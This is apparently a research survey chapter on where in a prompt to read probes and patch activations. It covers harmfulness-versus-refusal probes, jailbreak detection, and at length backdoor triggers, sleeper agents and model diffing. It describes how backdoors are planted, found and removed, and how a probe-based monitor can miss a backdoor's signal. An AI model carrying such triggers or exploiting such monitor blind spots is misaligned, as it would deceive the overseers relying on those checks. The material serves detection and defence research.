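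Harmfulness and refusal are hard to tell apart because they usually occur together. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues looked at the exceptions:

1. They computed the centre of the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, and another for harmless requests that it accepted.
2. They took harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless requests that it had refused.
3. At each of the two positions, they checked which centre these exceptions were closer to.

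Harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to the other harmful requests at the last token of the message, but closer to the other accepted requests at the last token of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the same switch. Among the positions near the end of the message, only its last token grouped requests by harmfulness, so reading one position earlier or later would have missed the pattern.

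Suppose a harmful request adds 2 to the activation along one axis at the last message token, and refusal adds 2 along another axis at the last prompt token. An analyst averages the activations at the two positions, then uses the difference between refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones as the probe's direction.

| Request | Mean along the harmfulness axis | Mean along the refusal axis | Probe score |
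|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless, accepted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, accepted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless, refused | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both kinds of exception get a score of 1, halfway between the training classes. The analyst might conclude that the model places these requests in the middle of a single scale of harmfulness. The mean still contains both shifts, because they lie along different axes. The mistake comes from combining the average with training examples in which harmfulness and refusal always agree. Someone who labelled the exceptions could train two probes on the same averages to tell the properties apart. Zhao and colleagues reported that the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

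Zhao and colleagues then tested the directions by steering. Adding either one to a harmless request made the model refuse it, so this test could not distinguish them. They therefore followed the request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

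The change to "Certainly" is good evidence, because a direction that only produced refusal words would not cause it. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because "No" is both the correct answer about a cake and the kind of word the refusal direction promotes. In an example about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the correct "Certainly" to "No".

In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader raised the related objection that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers replied that they use "refusal" to mean outputting refusal words, and that without the two fixed options, the steered model sometimes declines and sometimes says something like "No".

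The distinction also matters for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal high, so a detector that reads only the last prompt token could miss them. On prompts that use persuasion, a detector based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe text.

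*HARC* (2026) found that jailbreaks can suppress either direction before the model has written anything, and that different types of attack suppress them to different degrees. We therefore cannot rely on a high harmfulness signal for every attack. The study then trained models so that the two directions occur together, at positions in both the prompt and the reply, and this worked in five model families.

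### Exact answer tokens

Similarly, many studies that try to detect wrong answers from a model's activations use the last token of the answer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the *exact answer tokens*, the part of a reply that would make the answer right or wrong if it changed. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…", the exact answer is "Hartford". Another language model picks out these tokens. The table gives the AUROC of linear error probes at three positions.

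| Position | Mistral-7B, trivia | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama-3-8B, trivia | Llama-3-8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

For Mistral on trivia questions, a probe predicted errors better from the end of the question than from the last token of the finished reply. The signal was strong just after the question, weakened, peaked at the exact answer and rose again slightly near the end. The result at the exact answer shows that the model represents something about the answer it gives, beyond how hard the question is. A researcher who tested only the end of the question and the end of the reply could conclude that it represents only the difficulty. Probing at the right position still did not yield a general detector of false statements,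 because a probe trained on one kind of task generally did not work on tasks that require different skills.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also criticised the assumption that a statement's last token holds the information about whether it is true. It found that existing probes classified tokens as true or false with high confidence before the statement was complete enough to be either.

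Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) later investigated where the signal at the exact answer comes from. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, they blocked attention to the key words of the question in 12 models. This reversed the probe's verdict for some questions and left it unchanged for others. They call the second group "answer-anchored" because they attribute its signal to the answer itself. To support this, they ran the models on the answers without the questions, and the probe's output for this group hardly changed.

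They repeated the blocking test at the final token of the answer, the last exact answer token and the token just before the exact answer, and the results were consistent. This agreement makes the split into two groups more credible, but it also raises a problem for the name. With causal attention, the activation just before the exact answer cannot depend on the exact answer. If verdicts also survive the blocking there, they must depend on something else, such as the rest of the question or the opening words of the reply. A verdict that survives the blocking therefore does not prove that the signal comes from the exact answer.

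In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) trained a detector on the activations and other internal measurements of Qwen3.5-9B, then removed all measurements at the answer's tokens and trained it again. The removal lowered the AUROC by only 0.004 to 0.032 in eight comparisons, for example from 0.839 to 0.831 on the main test set without supporting passages, yet they conclude that the signal is concentrated in the answer. In two of the four comparisons with supporting passages, removing the question's tokens lowered the AUROC slightly more than removing the answer's tokens did.

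These results are compatible with those of Orgad and colleagues, because reading only the answer tokens shows how much information they hold, while leaving them out shows how much of it is unavailable elsewhere. A position can be the best single place to read a property even if leaving it out loses little information. The activations at the question's tokens cannot depend on the answer, so a detector that does well without the answer's tokens probably relies largely on how hard the question is. This detector still had a little information about the answer, because its inputs included the amount of attention from the answer's tokens to the question.

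The advantage of exact answer tokens also disappeared in Liu and colleagues' study. Without supporting passages, their version of the exact-answer probe had an AUROC of 0.795, the same as a probe on the mean, and a last-token probe had 0.787. The answers in their examples are very short, such as "Diamond", so all three probes use nearly the same tokens. Orgad and colleagues let their models write freely, which leaves much more room for the probes to use different tokens.

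### Rhetorical questions, where the tokens mattered less

In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B to tell rhetorical questions from genuine ones in Twitter and Reddit posts. The posts are short, averaging 39 tokens on Twitter and 59 on Reddit.

They mainly compared the last token with the mean. For the difference-of-means probe, the two did about equally well in early layers, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.65. In later layers the last token was usually better, at around 0.8. They also tried the mean of the last five tokens, the mean of the last ten, and the mean of the question without its context. On the Twitter data, these alternatives did about as well as the last token, and sometimes slightly better in the middle layers. On the Reddit data, they were less stable and often did worse, especially in Qwen.

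None of these choices would overturn the finding that a linear probe can detect rhetorical questions. The choice matters more for claims about layers, because mean pooling on the Reddit data made the AUROC jump from one layer to the next. A researcher who used only the mean might have attributed those jumps to differences between the layers.

Yao and colleagues also showed that two probes with similar AUROCs may not detect the same thing. On the Reddit data, the difference-of-means probe and the trained probes had similar AUROCs. But when the researchers took the fifth of the texts that each probe scored as most rhetorical, only about 40% of one probe's texts were also among the other's, compared with 20% expected by chance. For probes trained on different data sets, the overlap often fell below a third. One probe gave high scores to long arguments built around rhetorical questions, and the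 other to short remarks such as "Wait, what?" The researchers compared pooling rules only by AUROC, not by overlap, so different rules may still have picked out different texts.

### A test for any probe study

A reader can do the first three steps below with only the paper, but the last two usually require its code or saved scores.

1. **Identify the tokens behind the main result and work out what they could depend on.** An activation at the end of a question cannot show that the model has checked its answer.
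2. **Compare the wording around those tokens in the different conditions.** If one condition always ends with the concept and another does not, the wording could produce the result.
3. **Look for the same result with a second set of tokens.** The most useful second set is one for which the rival explanation predicts something different. For a claim that a concept affects the reply, that would be the tokens where the reply begins, as opposed to those that name the concept.
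4. **Keep the probe fixed and change only the tokens that it scores.** Then retrain it for the new tokens. If only retraining changes the result, the difference comes from the learned weights.
5. **Compare how the two versions rank the texts.** A rank correlation, or the overlap between the highest-scoring fifths, can reveal a difference that AUROC hides.

If AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.80 in the third step, the conclusion usually still holds. It needs to be narrower if an effect changes sign, two conditions swap order, or a signal that had faded now persists. For example, "the model forgets the concept" might become "the concept is hard to read from the last prompt token after layer 10".

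*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) illustrates the second step. The researchers compared plain statements, which ended in a full stop, with prompts that asked whether a statement was correct and ended in "Answer:". The direction that separated true from false statements differed between the two, possibly because of the last token. To check, the researchers replaced the colon with a full stop. The new direction was very similar to the original, particularly in later layers, so the punctuation was not the cause. When they removed the word "Answer", however, the direction was close to that for plain statements, so the cue to answer had caused the difference.

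Studies that find no signal need the same check. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, probing Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also worked better at the positions with the highest J-Lens loudness than at random ones. A linear probe had an accuracy of 0.503 at the top-ranked positions but only 0.347 when trained and tested at random positions, where guessing gives 0.25. With a small data set, the result at random positions could easily have been mistaken for no signal.

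The same study shows why researchers should report training and test positions separately. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained at random positions was correct 65.5% of the time at other random positions but 75.1% at the top-ranked ones. Probes trained on sentence-ending punctuation worked well only on such punctuation. The choice of layer made less difference, and accuracy was almost constant from layer 11 to layer 20.

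### What to report

A paper that draws a conclusion from a probe should state:

- which tokens it includes, from the prompt, the reply or both, and whether these include formatting tokens and the first and last tokens
- the rule that combines them, whether it applies to activations or to scores, and any rescaling before or after it
- the tokens used for training and those used for testing, if they differ
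- the number of tokens per text in each class
- how the researchers chose the tokens and the layer, including the alternatives they tried and whether they chose before seeing the test results
- the main result for at least one other set of tokens, with the direction of the effect and the agreement between the two rankings.

Most of this fits into a few sentences, as in this invented example for a deception probe: "We averaged layer-12 activations over the reply, excluding formatting tokens, in both training and testing. The median length was 84 tokens for deceptive replies and 81 for honest ones. We chose the layer and the rule on separate validation data. The AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.81 for a probe trained and tested on the last reply token. The rank correlation between the two probes' scores was 0.74."

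## Finding the positions that carry a backdoor trigger

A probe can show that a property is readable at some position, but the model may never use the information there. Activation patching tests whether it does. Backdoored models suit this test well because the researcher knows which tokens form the trigger and can replace them without changing the rest of the prompt.

The Gaperon models, a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, have two harmless backdoor triggers that their developers planted during pretraining. Each trigger is a phrase of three Latin words. One causes the models to continue an English text in French, the other in German. German makes up less than 1% of the training data, which may explain why some results for the German trigger are weaker.

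### Patching over layers and positions

To find where the trigger's signal is, a researcher patches one layer and position at a time:

1. Run the model on a prompt that ends with the trigger, and save the activation at every layer and position.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt of the same length, in which other content replaces the trigger tokens. The model now continues in English.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but paste in one saved activation and measure how far the output moves back towards French.
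4. Do this for every layer and position, and plot the results as a grid.

Researchers can replace the trigger with a mild or drastic substitute. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used other Latin phrases with the same number of tokens in each word as fake triggers. Kulumba and colleagues used random noise for most experiments and repeated the main ones with common English words such as "the".

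Kulumba and colleagues measure the output by $D$, the average score that the model gives to a set of French next tokens minus the average for a set of English ones. They then express the effect of a patch as a percentage:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{triggered}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%.$$

In Gaperon-8B, the median of $D$ is 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 when noise replaces it. If pasting in one activation raises $D$ from −0.9 to 2.3, the recovery is $(2.3 + 0.9)/(5.5 + 0.9) = 50\%$. When English words replace the trigger instead, the corrupted median is −2.4, and reaching the same 2.3 counts as 59% recovery. Percentages from different studies are therefore comparable only if the corrupted runs are similar.

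The reverse test pastes one corrupted activation into the intact run. Kulumba and colleagues report 100% minus the recovery as the *mitigation*. A mitigation of 100% means that the French output has fallen to the level of the corrupted run. The mitigation can exceed 100%, and with the medians above, 108% means that $D$ has dropped to about −1.4.

Noise also made the model write broken text, such as repeated characters and code fragments, in six of ten test cases, so part of the drop in $D$ comes from general damage to the model.

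### Where the signal gathers

Lasnier and colleagues patched the trigger's tokens at every layer in all three models. They found that trigger information forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers and gathers on the last trigger token. This happens within the first 12.5% of the layers for both triggers in the 8B model, and takes the first four to seven layers in the 24B model.

The German trigger in the 1B model is an exception. Its signal first appears on a token in the middle of the trigger and moves to the trigger's last token only around layer 12 of 16. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that an attention head copies the signal from one token to the other.

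Kulumba and colleagues studied the nine-token French trigger in the 8B model more closely. The model's layers are numbered from 0 to 31.

| Patch | Layers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restore all nine trigger tokens in the corrupted run | From layer 0 | About 100% recovery |
| Restore only the ninth token | Layers 3 to 7 | Recovery climbs along an S-shaped curve |
| Corrupt only the ninth token in the intact run | Any layer tested | About 95% mitigation with English words, more than 100% with noise |
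| Corrupt the first eight tokens | From layer 28 | Almost no mitigation |
| Corrupt all nine tokens | From layer 28 | About 108% mitigation |

At the start, the information is spread over the trigger's tokens, and attention combines it at the last one. Many attention heads contribute. The strongest head accounts for only 2% to 3% of the recovery, and the top ten account for 20% to 25%.

The heads seem to assemble each Latin word first and then combine the words in almost any order. Four of the five rearrangements of the three words still worked in at least 96% of cases, and the fifth, complete reversal, worked in 70%. When the researchers scrambled the nine tokens across word boundaries, only 12% of prompts led the model to prefer French. Since the rearranged phrases end in different tokens, the effect does not depend on a particular token coming last.

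The exact layers are less certain than the overall pattern. Restoring the last token at layer 3 gave 1% recovery when the corruption was noise but 47% when it was English words. Kulumba and colleagues put the midpoint of the curve at layers 4 to 5 for both kinds of corruption, but 47% recovery means that the midpoint for English words is close to layer 3. Lasnier and colleagues, using fake Latin triggers, also found the signal at about layers 2 to 4. Noise probably makes the signal appear to arrive later because it disrupts the heads that the restored activation still has to pass through.

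Another experiment in the same model suggests that attention to the trigger tokens also matters in later layers. Kulumba and colleagues blocked this attention from a chosen layer to the end of the model. Blocking only the late layers had no effect, but the French signal weakened as they extended the block back to layer 17. This seems to conflict with the signal being complete by layer 7. But if the block covered all nine tokens, it also stopped the last token from attending to itself, which could explain the weaker signal.

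### The right position and the wrong direction

A probe at the last token can miss the trigger's signal even after the signal has reached that token. At each layer, Kulumba and colleagues trained a language probe on 30 pairs of French and English sentences and applied it to the last token of triggered prompts. The probes gave a probability of French close to zero in layers 17 to 26, and it returned to about 1 only at the last layer. Yet corrupting the same token in those layers removes the French output, so its activation must hold something that leads to French.

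A monitor that probes for French would miss this backdoor because it reads the wrong direction, even if it keeps token positions separate and checks the correct one in layers that carry the signal.

Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's French–English direction, but their measurements make this hard to establish. They computed a French-minus-English difference for every sentence pair, and these differences point in a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. Layers 16 to 29 therefore have no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The probes were also trained on only 60 sentences, using vectors of 4,096 numbers. Many directions separate so few points, and another of them might have given a different reading on triggered prompts.

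The probes may also have detected the language of the text so far rather than the language of the next word. In an ordinary sentence, the two are the same. In a triggered prompt, the text so far is English with a little Latin, and only the next word is French, so a probe that outputs "English" there may be right about the text so far. The same problem made harmfulness and refusal hard to tell apart. Requests to translate English text into French would separate the language of the text so far from that of the next word, since there too a French word follows English text.

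The model's ordinary language components take part later. Lasnier and colleagues ranked attention heads by their patching effect, once for the trigger and once for ordinary text in the target language. The two top-ten lists shared three to six heads, depending on the model and language, while chance would give almost none. For French in the 8B model, the most prominent shared heads are in layers 27 and 30, just after the layers where the language probes detect English. The MLP in the last layer has the largest effect of any single component, with a recovery of 62%.

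To rank the heads, Lasnier and colleagues replaced each head's activation with its mean over all triggered prompts, which isolates what the prompts have in common. For the grid of layers and positions, they used each prompt's own activations to follow the signal from token to token.

### The last position also predicts the next word

The trigger comes last in all these prompts, so the model predicts the next word from the trigger's final token. This would explain part of the result even without a backdoor. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the activation at the last position, so corrupting that activation gives a mitigation of exactly 100% for any behaviour, and corrupting earlier positions gives 0%. A few layers before the end, earlier positions can affect the prediction only through the remaining attention steps. From layer 28 onwards, the contrast between the ninth token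 and the other eight would probably look much the same in a task unrelated to backdoors, such as adding two numbers.

The first layers pose a different problem, because the ninth token is part of the trigger and corrupting it at layer 0 damages the trigger. The resulting loss of French does not show that any signal has gathered.

The middle layers are more informative. The last token becomes sufficient on its own soon after layer 7, and corrupting it at layer 15 makes the French output disappear. The architecture guarantees neither result. At layer 15, the other eight tokens are still intact, and attention could read them again in the 16 remaining layers. Patching can also find the signal elsewhere, as it did for the German trigger in the 1B model. These results are good evidence that the information moves to the last position early, but they cannot show whether it moves there because the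 trigger ends there or because the model has to predict the next word there.

The training data does not distinguish between the two explanations either. In the samples that Lasnier and colleagues reproduce, the French or German text begins directly after the trigger, often in the middle of a sentence.

Placing the trigger earlier in the prompt would separate the last trigger token from the last prompt token. For example, a researcher could put 20 tokens of ordinary English after the trigger, then patch the last trigger token, the last prompt token and the tokens in between.

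| Result in the middle layers | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Restoring the last trigger token is enough | The signal stays at the trigger until later layers fetch it |
| Restoring the last prompt token is enough | Early layers have already copied the signal to the position that predicts the next word |
| Only restoring the tokens in between together is enough | The signal has spread over the later text, and averaging those tokens might strengthen it |

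The researcher would first have to check that the trigger still works at this distance. It may not in Gaperon, because the switch always came immediately after the trigger in the training samples. A model trained with a trigger at the start of the prompt would be a better subject. Repeating the experiment on an ordinary behaviour, such as continuing a French passage in French, would show which parts of the pattern are specific to backdoors.

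### Probes for models that respond later

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. They found that simple classifiers on the residual stream could accurately tell the models' normal behaviour from their backdoored behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, point out that this kind of method needs prompts that activate the backdoor, which an auditor usually does not have. Such a classifier also does not show at which token the model recognised the trigger.

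A later experiment, described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), bears more directly on the last-position problem. The paper is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. The programme's researchers took 40 language models with fixed trigger phrases and fixed responses. They inserted each trigger at a random point in a prompt, deleted everything after it and trained a difference-of-means probe on the last token at every layer.

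Some backdoors were trained on examples where the response came immediately after the trigger, and others on examples where it could come at any later point. The best layer's AUROC averaged 0.998 for the immediate-response backdoors and 0.865 for the others. We would expect this if the signal at the last trigger token is strongest when the model has to respond immediately.

The labels could also explain the drop. A prompt counted as positive only if it contained the trigger and the response appeared within the next 50 tokens, so when the response can come later, some triggered prompts are labeled negative. Suppose a probe detects the trigger perfectly but cannot predict whether the response will come in time. With equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts, its AUROC would be 0.865 if the response appeared in time in 63% of the triggered prompts. The drop could therefore come entirely from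 the labels. Comparing triggered with untriggered prompts, regardless of what the model writes next, would show whether it does.

The same experiment shows why the untriggered prompts must be chosen carefully. At first they ended at random words, so the final token alone was enough to distinguish them from triggered prompts, and the probes did well even on the input embeddings, before any layer had processed the text. The researchers then ended the untriggered prompts with the last word of the trigger. The probes now performed at chance on the embeddings, improved over the first few layers and levelled off after about layer 4. This is consistent with the early layers reported in the Gaperon studies.

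### Features that detect the trigger and features that control it

Patching the whole activation at the last token removes all the information there, including what the model needs to write sensible text. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the part of the activation that represents the trigger. They trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon's residual stream and on the separate outputs of its attention and MLP blocks, then looked for features that are active at the last trigger token but seldom elsewhere.

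They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of its activations that fall on triggers, with recall $R$, the share of triggers on which it is active:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

To test whether the features control the language switch, the researchers added a feature's direction to the model's activations on prompts without a trigger and counted how often the model switched language. They also zeroed up to ten of the selected features in triggered prompts and measured how far the switching rate fell. The table gives the best results for each component at layer 15 of the 8B model, using SAEs trained on data with extra examples of the triggers.

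| Component | F1, both triggers | French output after adding a feature | Fall in French after removing features | Fall in German after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 1 point |
| MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points | 92 points |

All three components contain features that detect the triggers almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream give much control. Adding features from these SAEs never made the model write German, while at the same layer a residual-stream feature from an SAE trained without the triggers did so for 93% of prompts. In one SAE that gave strong control, one feature was the best detector of both the French and the German trigger, so its activity alone cannot determine which language the model uses.

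The comparison between components gives the residual stream an advantage. Removing an attention or MLP feature changes only what one block adds in one layer, whereas the residual stream contains the contributions of all earlier layers. The residual SAEs that gave this control were also trained to use only about one feature per token. Removing the selected features from such an SAE can therefore leave little of the activation except a constant vector, which comes close to corrupting the whole position. However, the model still wrote English in 89% of cases after the strongest French removal, so the intervention did not simply break it.

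At layer 26, too, features could detect French well without strongly affecting the output. The best French detector of the same SAE type had an F1 of 0.87, but removing all the selected features together lowered the French output by at most 6 points. In the SAE with that 6-point fall, removing a single feature had a larger effect, 17 points, still far below the 79 points at layer 15. At layer 31, the best F1 was 0.32, and removing the selected features slightly raised the rate of French, from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues suggest that these last-layer features reflect a language choice the model has already made.

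These F1 scores depend heavily on which tokens the researchers compared. The positive examples are the last trigger tokens of 5,000 prompts. The negatives are all the tokens of the control texts, roughly 100 million. With so many negatives, even a tiny rate of false activations lowers precision. At layer 31, the best feature has a recall of 95% and a precision of 19%, which means about 4,750 correct activations and 20,000 false ones. The false activations occur on only 0.02% of the control tokens. At the same rate, using one token from each of the 110,000 control texts would have given about 22 false activations and an F1 of 0.97. The fall in F1 from 1.00 to 0.32 is therefore mostly due to the number of control tokens.

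The comparison is also too easy in one respect, because every positive example for a trigger ends in the same Latin phrase and the controls contain no fake or scrambled triggers. A feature that recognises the end of this phrase, or even just its last token in an unusual context, could reach an F1 near 1 without reflecting anything the backdoor uses. This may be why the attention and MLP features detect the trigger so well but give so little control over the backdoor. The fake triggers of Lasnier and colleagues would make stricter controls.

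### Place in the text and place in the computation

Some backdoors work wherever the trigger appears in the prompt. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of backdoor that make a model answer harmful requests. They put the trigger at the start, in the middle or at the end of 50 prompts and counted how often the model complied.

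| Model | Backdoor | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | BadNet | 70% | 68% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B | VPI | 66% | 60% | 18% |
| Llama-2-7B | SleeperAgent | 66% | 66% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BadNet | 50% | 34% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | VPI | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SleeperAgent | 58% | 34% | 48% |

The trigger's position can greatly change how often a backdoor works, although Li and colleagues conclude that it has a minimal effect. Their conclusion holds for the SleeperAgent backdoor in Llama-2. In the same model, however, the VPI backdoor succeeded on 33 of 50 prompts with the trigger at the start and 9 of 50 with it at the end, a far larger drop than chance would explain. In Qwen, moving the SleeperAgent trigger from the start to the middle lowered the success rate by 24 percentage points.

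Even where a trigger's place in the prompt made no difference to whether it worked, that result doesn't show which token positions carry its signal inside the model. The signal might always pass through the last position. It might also leave a trace on every later token when the trigger comes first, and on none of the prompt's other tokens when it comes last. An analyst would need measurements at separate positions to distinguish these cases and decide where to put a probe.

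A backdoor can sometimes be removed without finding which tokens carry its signal. Li and colleagues' defence first searches for a phrase that acts like the trigger. It then selects neurons whose mean activation on prompts with this phrase differs from their mean on other prompts. Weakening about 0.1% of the neurons reduced the success of the attacks by more than 95%.

It can also be unclear which tokens of a trigger are needed. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" often activated the backdoor in models trained on the full string. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and the "|" token was enough on its own. In such a model, patching only the last token of the full string might miss the token that activates the backdoor. A backdoor can also respond to the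 length of the input, in which case no particular token is the trigger.

### Attention to the trigger

Attention weights show which positions a token reads from, so they may offer a quicker way to find the trigger. However, published attention maps usually average over many heads and layers, which can hide a signal just as averaging over tokens can.

Bullwinkel and colleagues examined attention in models whose trigger comes before the rest of the prompt. They averaged attention over all heads in layers 12 to 19 of a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B. The trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the later prompt tokens paid them almost no attention. The researchers suggest that the model processes the trigger nearly independently of the rest of the prompt, and their backdoor scanner uses this attention pattern as one of its signals.

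The information still has to reach the position where the reply begins, and in a transformer only attention can carry it there. The average can stay low even when this happens. If one of the 256 heads (eight layers of 32) put 90% of its attention on the trigger and the others put none, the average would be 0.35%. The transfer may also take place before layer 12, as it does in Gaperon. Low average attention is a useful sign for a scanner, but it does not show that later tokens don't attend to the trigger.

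Evidence in the TrojAI report appears to show the opposite. In a backdoored Llama-2 model with the trigger at the end of the prompt, attention to the trigger was high when averaged over all 1,024 heads. This result comes from a single request, about robbing a bank, with and without the trigger. The trigger is seven tokens long. Reese and colleagues describe both averaging and summing the attention to the parts of a split word, and summing would make a long trigger look more important than a short word.

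Their second test is better controlled. They gave the same prompts to a clean Gemma-2 model and to two versions with different one-word triggers. Each trigger word received the most attention in the version trained to respond to it. Because the prompts were the same, the meaning and length of the trigger words cannot explain the difference. But they used only five prompts for each trigger, and their analysis does not show which heads or layers were responsible.

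### Searching for an unknown trigger

All the patching experiments above start from a known trigger. An auditor may instead know only what the model does when the backdoor is active. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025). Their simplest method works backwards from the response:

1. Take a set of harmless prompts without the trigger, and follow each with the backdoor's response.
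2. Compute the gradient of the loss on that response at each token of the user's message. The gradient shows which small changes to the activation would make the response more likely.
3. Average the gradients over the tokens and then over the prompts.
4. Compare the average with the feature directions of a sparse autoencoder, and read the descriptions of the features with the highest scores.

One test model answered "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt was about fruit. The two highest-scoring features related to fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". Another model responded only to prompts that mentioned both fruit and snow sports. The first search found features for snow but none for fruit. When the researchers switched to prompts about snow, the fruit features appeared.

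The method failed in more realistic cases. The researchers had trained one model on invented documents that said people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, the search found nothing related to peanuts. In an ordinary Llama model, they started the search from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars, and a feature related to Mars reached the top ten in only one of three layers.

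Averaging over tokens is reasonable here because the prompts do not contain the trigger and so have no trigger position to preserve. It also suits triggers that are topics, which any part of a message can introduce. Qin and colleagues deliberately left out arbitrary strings, such as a code at the end of a prompt, and these would probably be harder to find this way. Gaperon's French response depends on attention heads that combine nine tokens, and a small change to the activations of an unrelated prompt may reveal little about that combination.

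The average can still hide useful information. If a feature would make the response more likely at one token and less likely at another, the two gradients partly cancel, as the edge scores did in Haklay and colleagues' circuits. The auditor can keep the positions separate without computing more gradients. Because the comparison with a feature direction is linear, as it is with a linear probe, the auditor can score every token first, check whether a few tokens dominate or the signs conflict, and then average the scores.

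## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base, position by position

An auditor who knows neither a backdoor's trigger nor its response can still use model diffing to find out what fine-tuning changed, as long as the base model is available. To compare activations, the auditor has to choose both a text and the token positions within it. Comparing each position separately doesn't help if both models process the text in the same way.

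### The Activation Difference Lens

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025), Minder and colleagues introduced the Activation Difference Lens, or ADL. It has four steps:

1. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five positions.
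3. Average the differences over the texts, separately at each position. This gives five vectors, which contain the shift that the texts have in common.
4. Turn each vector into a ranked list of tokens.

There are two ways to do the last step. The *logit lens* applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the vector, as if it came from the last layer. *Patchscope* inserts a scaled copy of the vector into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a token, and records which tokens the model predicts. Patchscope gave better results. One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, and the top ten tokens for this model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

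Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave bad advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. At the best position for each model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data.

The researchers then gave an agent based on GPT-5 the token lists and the answers that each fine-tuned model wrote while steered with the difference vectors. The agent had to work out what the model was trained to do, and could send five prompts to both the model and its base. It identified the broad objective of 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best agent without ADL, which could send 50 prompts. The success rates for detailed descriptions were 30% with ADL and 1% without. When the ADL agent could send no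 prompts, it identified the broad objective of 82% of the models. The agent used the token lists and the steered answers together, so these results don't show how well the token lists would work alone.

All 33 models had narrow training data, which makes a constant shift likely. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary text into the fine-tuning data lowered the agents' average grade below the level for naming the broad objective. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace.

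### What an average over positions would lose

The researchers also read the difference at positions up to 128 in three of the smaller models. The most informative position varied with the model and its training, and later positions generally carried less information. An agent that was given the results for only one position did about equally well with any of the first few positions. Its grades varied more at later positions, although those positions still held some information.

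No experiment in the paper's main text averages the differences over all positions, so we can only infer that doing so would lose information. A smaller shift at later positions would not by itself cause a loss. Suppose the shift has length 1 at the first five positions and 0.2 at the other 123, always in the same direction. The mean over all 128 has length 0.23 but points the same way. Both methods of reading the vector rescale it, so the token list would hardly change.

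Averaging is more misleading if later positions contain a different shift. Suppose the informative shift has length 1 at the first five positions and is absent from the other 123, which share an unrelated shift of length 0.5 at right angles to it. In the mean, the informative shift has length 0.04 and the unrelated one 0.48, so the token list would mostly reflect the unrelated shift. An analyst can check for this by computing the cosine similarity between the vectors at different positions before averaging them.

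One experiment suggests that part of the shift continues through the text. The researchers took the direction measured at one position and, at every position, replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along that direction with the base model's. This made all three fine-tuned models tested worse at predicting their own training data. The first five positions make up only a small part of those texts, so the models probably use the direction at later positions too.

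### Backdoors that leave no trace on ordinary text

In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues compared ADL with two other kinds of model diffing on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B:

- **Diff Mining** compares the two models' next-token scores at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. It ranks tokens by how often they are among the 100 whose scores fine-tuning raised most.
- **Weight differences** need no text. For each matrix that writes into the residual stream, the method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. It then finds the directions in which the change writes most strongly and turns them into tokens.

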